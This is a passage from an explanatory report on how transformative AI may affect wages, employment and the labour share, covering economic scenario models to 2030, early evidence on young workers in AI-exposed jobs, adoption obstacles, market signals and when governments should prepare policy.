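| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
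| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of human tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With the paper's settings, wages collapse to about 64% below their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make the remaining human work scarce again.

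Faster automation can speed up wage growth, up to a point. If some tasks always remain for humans, then under the same settings long-run wages grow at twice the rate of automation, as long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 9%, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7%, so automation could go several times faster than in the past without lowering the average wage in the long run. These thresholds would be lower if machines were less productive than Korinek and Suh assume.

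A government could also restrict automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would wait until year 14 to do so. Wages would keep rising, but the country would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have had.

### A model of the years to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published through its research institute, covers a shorter period in more detail. Its three scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

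The scenarios split workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), and AI can directly affect only this group's tasks. The other group includes builders, drivers and cleaners. Each scenario is mainly a set of assumptions about how much work AI does in 2030 and how it does it.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
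|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work affected (the product) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The next step divides the gain between workers and owners of capital. To a first approximation,

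rise in wages = average productivity gain − (0.4 / 0.6) × rise in the price of capital

where 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of income that capital and labour start with, and the price of capital is what it costs to rent a machine. In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain averaged over all human work is about 5.4%. If investors supplied any number of machines at today's price, workers would receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that it takes a 1% higher price to attract 3% more capital. The price then rises by 4.6%, and wages rise by only about 2%.

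The last step models how workers move between jobs each month. As AI reduces demand for cognitive workers, their pay falls slowly, closing half the gap each year to the level at which firms would employ them all. Until pay reaches that level, firms lay people off. In the modest scenario, a laid-off accountant's search for work as an electrician is 17% as effective as a search for another office job. That figure drops to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

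These are the results for the start of 2030. Figures with a plus or minus sign are comparisons with the same economy without AI.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
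| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Workers as a group gain less in the extreme scenario than in the substantial one, although GDP rises four times as much. The arithmetic is easy to check. If GDP without AI is 100, labour receives 60 and capital receives 40. In the extreme scenario,

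labour income = 132.4 × 0.452 ≈ 59.8

capital income = 132.4 × 0.548 ≈ 72.6

so labour income barely changes and capital income rises by 81%. The published figure for labour is 0.5% higher than without AI, and another route gives the same answer. The average wage is 9.7% higher, but only 88.1% of the labour force has a job, compared with 96.2% normally, and 1.097 × 88.1 / 96.2 ≈ 1.005.

Total pay stays flat because cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31% while other workers' rises by nearly the same amount of money. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. They know of no precedent for a transfer that large in response to new technology.

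Some of these numbers depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure well. If investors in the extreme scenario respond only a third as strongly to a higher price of capital, the average wage ends 9.2% below its no-AI path. If they supply unlimited capital at today's price, it ends 30.1% above. For cognitive workers, the speed at which pay adjusts matters just as much. If it adjusts at once, their wages end 42% lower but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If half the adjustment takes seven years, their wages end 2.8% higher and 24% of them are unemployed. The prediction that cognitive workers suffer large losses in either pay or jobs is therefore robust, but the 11.5% pay cut is not.

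Workers can also do badly when AI is less capable, because mediocre automation takes away just as many tasks and leaves less new wealth to share. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's disruption and a weak supply of capital. In this case, GDP rises by 7.2% but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain.

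### What the public expects

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40% thought AI would never make one.

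The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third, and someone who lost a job to AI to need about eight months to find one in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030, using that person's answers. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%.

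The growth figures come from the model, and the survey did not ask about GDP, so they don't mean that Americans expect an economic boom. The median across those 3,259 separate results was 5.3% a year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for growth forecasts, the median for 2050 was 2.8%.

People also gave lower estimates for their own jobs. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but their median estimate for their own working hours was 27%. If AI could do 27% of all cognitive work, that would be about 17% of all human work, slightly less than in the modest scenario. These workers may know their own jobs better than they know AI, or they may underestimate how replaceable they are.

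### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is robotics. Builders and electricians earn a third more in the extreme scenario because AI makes other things cheaper but can't do their work. Capable robots would raise GDP further but also remove the jobs that displaced office workers are expected to move into. Wages outside cognitive work would then rise less or fall, and labour's share of income would probably drop further.

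The model also omits slumps in demand. If laid-off accountants stop eating out, waiters can lose their jobs too, so unemployment could spread to occupations that AI doesn't directly affect. Building data centres raises demand while it lasts, and the model leaves that out as well.

Retraining or income support could soften the losses, while limits on AI would reduce both the gains and the displacement. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands for a pause as obstacles that the scenarios leave out.

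AI speeds up research very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The model gives research a set share of GDP and assumes that its results accumulate slowly and that new ideas do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues call the effect a likely lower bound. A larger effect on research would raise output, but what it would do to wages is less clear. In an extension of their earlier model, Korinek and Suh found that automated research could raise wages again after a collapse, because new technology makes everyone's work more productive. Faster progress would also make the collapse happen sooner.

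The model also assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage, so an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced one. This understates the losses of people who change occupation. On the other hand, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

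### What stays scarce

In *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) told an audience at the Bank of England that land was the main bottleneck in production for most of history, and that labour has been since industrialisation. If machines can do nearly all work, firms can add labour by building more machines, and something else becomes the bottleneck.

People could still earn wages in such an economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, argues that a person's pay would be capped at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing a bookkeeper took computing power worth $20,000 a year, no firm would pay a bookkeeper more than that. The cap is above zero because computing power has other valuable uses. But it doesn't rise as the economy grows, so the labour share shrinks towards nothing. In Restrepo's model,

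labour share ≤ H / (H + Q)

where H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work and Q is the computing power of all machines. When the two are equal, workers receive at most half of income. When machines have a thousand times as much, workers receive at most 0.1%.

If machines supply some of every essential kind of work, the price of machine work sets the price for all of it. A common argument is that people would still specialise in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in trade. Restrepo responds that a small country trading with a vast one has to accept the vast one's prices.

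Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before it. In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that this follows if the economy goes from no automation to full automation, but not if it starts from today's partial automation. Korinek and Suh's model supports the objection, because its wages under full automation are the same as with no machines and far below their peak under partial automation.

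Land, minerals and energy may be harder to multiply than workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even under business-as-usual automation. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than machinery. The fixed resource makes each additional machine less useful, so investment slows and fails to keep up with automation.

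Scarce resources also affect what a wage can buy. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that computers, robots and human labour could become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. A worker might spend $40 of every $100 on food and housing and $60 on everything else. If food and housing double in price and everything else halves, the same purchases cost $110, so the worker is poorer on an unchanged wage even though most of what they buy is cheaper.

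The best hope for high wages is work that people value because a person does it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machinery, wages in their model can rise as much as output, or a hundredfold if 10% of tasks stay human permanently. If none do, wages end up no higher than they would be without machines. Keeping a fairly small share of work human could therefore raise wages enormously, provided that people keep paying for that work as it becomes more expensive.

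Restrepo doubts that they would. An AI therapist might know a patient perfectly and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. This argument is persuasive where customers mainly want a result, but less so for sport, the example Thompson and colleagues use, because spectators pay to see human struggle. Korinek similarly distinguishes barriers that may fade, such as mistrust of machines and legal requirements, from more lasting reasons to want a person, such as religious practice, human connection and oversight of AI.

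Even if demand for human work remains strong, it may not support many people, because a few workers can sometimes serve a whole market, as when millions of fans watch the same few athletes. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, one possible outcome is that a shrinking minority earns ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having machines do the same work.

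## Adoption and the economic record so far

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, AI's economic effect depends on how much people use it as well as on what it can do. By late 2026 use had spread quickly but remained light, and nobody could confidently attribute much of the change in national statistics to AI. The clearest warning sign is a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties in AI-exposed jobs, though economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

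### From a capable model to a changed economy

If a model can assess insurance claims as well as a person, someone still has to connect it to the claims records, settle who pays when it wrongly rejects a claim, satisfy the regulator, and persuade staff to stop redoing its work before it changes anything at an insurer. The insurer then has to reorganise. If AI cuts an assessment from a day to a minute but every claim still waits a week for a manager's signature, customers get their money only a day sooner.

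These hurdles are higher in some industries than in others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* contrasts software developers and freelance editors, who can adopt AI fairly easily, with professionals in law, finance and medicine, who face more regulation and greater risks. Radiology is the usual example. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in short supply. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

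Cost is another obstacle. A system that checks tyre wear from photographs might cost $300,000 to build and save a garage $10,000 a year. One garage would not buy it, but a chain of 100 would recover the cost in under four months. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, Krass reports that MIT researchers who accounted for such costs found automation with computer vision attractive for less than 4% of US labour compensation. The researchers expect firms to automate many tasks partly and few completely. Cheaper AI, or a supplier that spreads the cost over many customers, would raise the percentage.

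### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such obstacles will determine how fast AI changes the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products built with it and from the spread of those products. Spread starts with early adopters and ends with people and institutions adapting to the technology. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until owners had rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. On this view, a jump in benchmark scores is a poor guide to economic change, because a good model is still far from a useful product.

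*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites evidence that workers have taken up generative AI faster than any other new technology. Yet a Brookings review of the research reports census data showing that fewer than a fifth of US firms use AI in any capacity. Workers often start using AI on their own, and many who have tried a chatbot seldom use it. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used one at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers offered encouragement, tools and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Counting everyone who has ever used AI therefore exaggerates how much work has changed.

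A more fundamental reply is that AI can do part of the integration itself. An AI agent can write the software that links it to a claims database, clean up the records and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI that could work from ordinary instructions through ordinary accounts would need even less preparation, because a firm could take it on much like a remote employee. Epoch AI set models up in roughly this way in a trial on its own staff's work, and the best of them fell short of its standard, though better models may meet it. AI would probably shorten the technical delays much more than the legal ones. An agent can draft a contract assigning liability but can't make the other side sign it, and a regulator may want a year of patient data however quickly the software is ready.

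oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the inference from a slow start. The effects may arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. The same essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. So the two sides disagree less about the next decade's jobs than the titles suggest. People who expect TED-AI by 2030 disagree with both, since it would by definition match top experts at integration too.

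### The US figures in late 2026

The U.S. unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low enough to rule out mass displacement so far. The rate is less informative about hiring, because graduates who give up looking for work or take jobs in cafés aren't counted as unemployed. Unemployment can also stay low when employers add no jobs, as happened that month, if the working-age population grows slowly. AI might explain some of the weak hiring, but so might trade policy, borrowing costs or caution after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

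The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that hourly output in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This is near the long-run average and at the low end of the past two years' range. A boost of 0.68 percentage points a year, Aghion and Bunel's estimate, could easily go unnoticed, because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons. Integrating AI can also lower measured productivity at first. If a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to connect AI to its systems, it has 5% fewer people producing what it sells, and the statistics largely leave out the value of what the five are building. Economists call the resulting dip and recovery a productivity J-curve.

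Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. The International Business Times noted in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. Labour shares of 55% or 60%, like those in the forecasts, usually include an estimate for the self-employed or measure income differently. Models of automation predict a fall, but the labour share had been drifting down for about two decades before ChatGPT, and it falls whenever profits grow faster than pay. Profits from selling chips to data centres lower it even if the chips never replace any workers. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI lowers the labour share by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030, so an effect of that size would be hard to see in 2026.

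The most suggestive figure is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs in the United States relative to the pre-pandemic trend, from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept following its pre-pandemic trend, which is not guaranteed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, when hardly any firm had automated anything with a chatbot, and lists the correction of pandemic overhiring among the causes.

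Companies' explanations for their job cuts don't settle whether AI caused them. The Brookings review points out that it can look better for an executive to blame AI for a hiring freeze than to admit having hired too many people. Other firms give reasons unrelated to AI. Amazon announced more than 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while pushing into AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company attributed them to reducing bureaucracy.

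### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use the payroll records of ADP, a company that pays staff on behalf of other firms. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would have employed more young people than they did. The shortfall is

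1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

AI would explain some features of this pattern well. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not decline similarly where people mainly use it to help with their own work. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the size of the gap depends on which differences the researchers adjust for. This table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using firms observed since 2018.

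| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last estimate is small enough, relative to its margin of error, to be consistent with no effect. Adjusting for education removes a false signal if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the textbook knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

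The timing is also ambiguous. Jobs exposed to AI gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its old level in late 2022, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising, so a simple return to normal does not explain those 17 points well.

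ADP's customers may not be typical either. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. This supports the finding for private office work but is a reason not to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

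Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, avoids the problem of unrepresentative firms by using government records of employers and employees, which classify workers by industry instead of occupation. In the most exposed fifth of industries, with each industry counted separately in each state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately, which weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised around a chatbot within months. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else may have changed at the same time.

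In a newer study, *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) follow graduates instead of jobs. They find that new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13% less. They measure exposure by the jobs each subject used to lead to, so a subject's exposure doesn't change when its graduates take other jobs. This may explain why they find lower earnings where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find steady pay. A computing graduate who becomes a shop assistant lowers computing graduates' average earnings but doesn't affect programmers' salaries. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026*, is more sceptical that AI exposure is causing young graduates' difficulties, and notes that fewer of them than in 2017 work in jobs that don't require a degree.

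### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is replacing young workers, the losses should be largest at firms that have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours through Statistics Denmark. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared how adopters and non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived.

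Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot adoption had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cause it.

The small effect makes more sense given how little time chatbots saved. In the most supportive workplaces, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is about 13.5% of a Danish working day, so an hour saved by each of those workers is about 2.6% of total working time in those workplaces. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking what the AI had written.

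This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, but the records end in December 2024, before agents could do much work unsupervised. Comparing firms also misses effects that reach all of them. For example, a translation agency that doesn't use AI may still stop hiring juniors because its clients now translate routine documents themselves.

The Budget Lab at Yale University published a report on the whole US labour market in October 2025, which Brookings summarises. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed in 33 months, and that workers from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. The Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no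 connection between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

That result is compatible with a serious problem for the young. In the ADP data, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of 22- to 25-year-olds, and that age group made up less than a tenth of all workers. An 11% fall therefore amounts to

0.57 × 0.11 × 0.10 ≈ 0.6%

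of total employment at most, spread over three and a half years. Total employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6% over the same period.

### What financial markets can reveal

Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so market prices contain a kind of forecast. The most relevant price is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and firms that expect a boom want to borrow. Both push the rate up. The textbook formula is

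real interest rate = ρ + γ × g

where g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how impatient people are, and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a rising path. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

A modest chance of a boom moves the rate much less. Suppose investors expect either ten years of 2% growth or four such years followed by six at 30%. With the same settings, the return on a ten-year bond would be:

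| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 8.2% |

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 2% above inflation. The yield would probably have been higher if most bond investors saw an even chance of explosive growth by 2035, but it could easily be consistent with a 10% chance. It is lower than even the first row, so the formula's settings are clearly too crude to infer a probability from the level of rates. A sustained rise in rates would be more informative, provided that government borrowing or central bank policy didn't explain it. Fear of automation could also hold rates down, because workers who expect to lose their wages have a reason to save more.

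Share prices are harder to interpret. A simple formula values a share at its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect. A share paying $5 with a required return of 7% and expected growth of 3% is worth $125. If expected growth rises to 5%, the value doubles to $250. If faster growth across the economy also raises the required return to 9%, the value returns to $125. A high price for one chipmaker may therefore mean only that investors expect it to receive much of the spending on AI. The companies that gain most from a takeoff might not exist yet, or governments might tax away most of the profits.

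Investment in data centres shows that executives expect AI to pay off, though some may be investing mainly because they fear falling behind. It also raises GDP as soon as construction starts, whether or not anyone later finds the AI useful. A construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is making the economy more productive.

Revenue is better evidence of use, because customers are paying and could stop. Todd put the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026, equal to about 0.3% of US output, though many of their customers are abroad. If that revenue grew fivefold in each of the next two years, the low end of the AI Futures Project's assumption for the leading developer, it would reach $2.5 trillion, or about 8% of US output. Growth that fast may well not last, but revenue could go from negligible to very large in less time than economists usually need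 to detect a change in productivity.

### Whether weak effects count against a takeoff

Weak aggregate effects from AI should lower a forecaster's estimate of a takeoff more if they expected a coming takeoff to have produced strong effects by now. For example, a forecaster might start with a 20% chance of a takeoff by 2030 and think weak effects in 2026 are 98% likely without a takeoff and 90% likely if one is coming. Seeing weak effects should then lower the 20% only to about 19%. If they had instead thought weak effects were only 30% likely with a takeoff coming, they should lower it to about 7%.

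Most detailed takeoff scenarios are of the first kind, beginning with AI speeding up research inside a few companies that employ far too few people to affect national employment. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is therefore much more relevant to that part of the argument than the unemployment rate. The economic record is stronger evidence about adoption. AI's abilities improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, but employers were slow to turn them into measurable output. Anyone who expects a capable model to transform the economy within months has to explain why the next models will be different. One possible explanation is that they will do their own integration, but this is still a prediction.

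Brookings reports that 77% of the tasks businesses ran by connecting their own software to Claude were automated, compared with about half of the uses in the Claude chatbot, so a shift from chatting to built-in automation should affect jobs more. If it does, the gap in the payroll data should spread from 22-year-olds to experienced workers, and a study like the Danish one should start to find losses concentrated at the firms that use AI most. Both changes would be hard to explain without AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) updates the payroll figures every month, so a spreading payroll gap would show up long before GDP moved.

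## How forecasts bear on when to act

Monthly payroll figures could warn a government that AI is displacing workers, but a warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Whether to prepare now or wait depends on four quantities:

- **Lead time:** how long a policy takes to design, pass and put into operation.
- **Warning time:** how long before large effects on incomes the evidence becomes strong enough to make politicians act.
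- **The cost of acting too early:** wasted money, plus any harm from a policy that turns out to fit badly.
- **The loss from acting too late:** the extra damage if the policy is not ready when people need it.

### A simple rule

Let p be the chance that large effects arrive before a response begun later could be ready. Let C be the cost of needless preparation and D the loss from lateness. Preparing now saves D with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile if

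D / C > (1 − p) / p

| Chance that the change outruns a later response (p) | Prepare now if lateness would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the cost of needless preparation |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 50% | 1 times |
| 75% | a third |

The rule is only an illustration, since nobody can measure p or D precisely and some preparations would be useful even if AI had little effect. But it shows why a government might sensibly prepare for something it thinks unlikely.

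Because lead times differ, one forecast can imply different values of p for different policies. Suppose a payment through an existing benefits office takes six months to arrange, and a new tax with its own agency takes five years. If there is a 10% chance that large effects will come with less than six months' warning, and a 50% chance of less than five years' warning, then p is 10% for the payment and 50% for the tax. The payment has to pass the ninefold test, but the tax only has to pass the onefold test. Other things being equal, governments should start earliest on the policies that take longest to set up.

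Preparing now can be worthwhile even if the median forecast is late. In *Broad timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI but also a chance of about one in five that it arrives within five years. For a policy that takes five years to prepare, with no useful warning and no delay before the economic effects, p would be 20%, and preparing now would be justified if being late did more than four times as much harm as preparing too early. Slow adoption would lower p, perhaps by a lot.

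### Why speed can matter more than the date

Suppose a policy takes four years to prepare. The government can start in January 2027 or wait for convincing evidence. Large effects come one year after that evidence in a fast takeoff and six years after it in a slow one.

| Convincing evidence | Takeoff | Large effects | If it starts in 2027 | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Fast | 2029 | Two years late | Three years late |
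| 2028 | Slow | 2034 | On time | On time |
| 2038 | Fast | 2039 | On time | Three years late |
| 2038 | Slow | 2044 | On time | On time |

Waiting for evidence works in both slow-takeoff cases and fails in both fast ones, even if the evidence arrives ten years later. The date does matter for a government that starts preparing now, which would be ready for a fast takeoff in 2039 but not for one in 2029. If it knew that the effects would come in 2039, it could safely wait until 2035 to start, but forecasters' ranges are far too wide for it to know this.

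Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI soon still disagree about policy because they disagree about how fast takeoff will be. Their views differ on what would happen if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI would become vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changed, and would then produce centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, AI would have to automate its physical supply chain first, so people would see changes in the physical world before AI could fully automate science. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. If the fast view is right, economic statistics would give very little warning.

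When takeoff starts may still indicate how fast it will be. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeoff would probably be slower if it came later, partly because AI will probably automate the fastest feedback loops first, and partly because if improvements are hard to achieve, takeoff would both start later and proceed more slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests one reason earlier AGI could mean a slower takeoff: faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for sudden software gains once AI does the research.

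These arguments are easier to reconcile than they look. A late takeoff could be a sign that progress is hard and so likely to stay slow, but it doesn't follow that deliberately delaying AI would make the eventual takeoff slower.

### The value of waiting for information

Waiting has a value that the simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Suppose a reform costs 40, which nobody can recover, and is worth 100 if AI displaces many workers and nothing otherwise. Each outcome has a 50% chance. Then

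value of acting now = 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10

value of waiting to find out = 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30

Waiting is better than acting now because half the time it avoids wasting 40, though acting now is better than never acting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning, known as real options, to firms deciding when to adopt AI.

The second calculation assumes that a late reform works as well as an early one. If delay cuts the reform's benefit from 100 to 60, waiting is also worth 10 and no longer has an advantage over acting now. If decisive evidence arrives too late for a response, the reform may achieve nothing, which would make waiting equivalent to not acting.

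In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that decisive information about AI may come only once intervention is costlier or less effective, so regulators may have to accept a lower standard of evidence. Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to be resolved before events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain.

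That may be too pessimistic about economic effects, which could build up over years in a slow takeoff. But even the basic measurements are in dispute. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. They disagree most about the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

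Governments can also run a pilot instead of committing fully or waiting. A firm that pilots AI pays a small amount to learn how it works in its own organisation, and can decide on a full launch later. The pilot is worthwhile only if it improves what the firm can do then. For a government, a trial that finds the faults in a payment system could take years off the lead time.

Another option is to lengthen the warning time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that both learn about a technology by using more of it and by letting time pass. Scaling up can't be undone, and the firm cares less than society does about harm or gains more from success, so it may move too fast. The regulator caps how far the technology can grow in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. If the firm stays below the cap, it probably sees a reason for caution,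 and its restraint helps society too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they consider. A slower pace also gives more time to build institutions, a benefit their model can include. However, the model has only one firm and a regulator that can enforce the cap. A national cap would be less useful if development moved abroad.

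### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement calling for immediate action on AI's economic impact. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported nearly 2,000 signatures within days, from people as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

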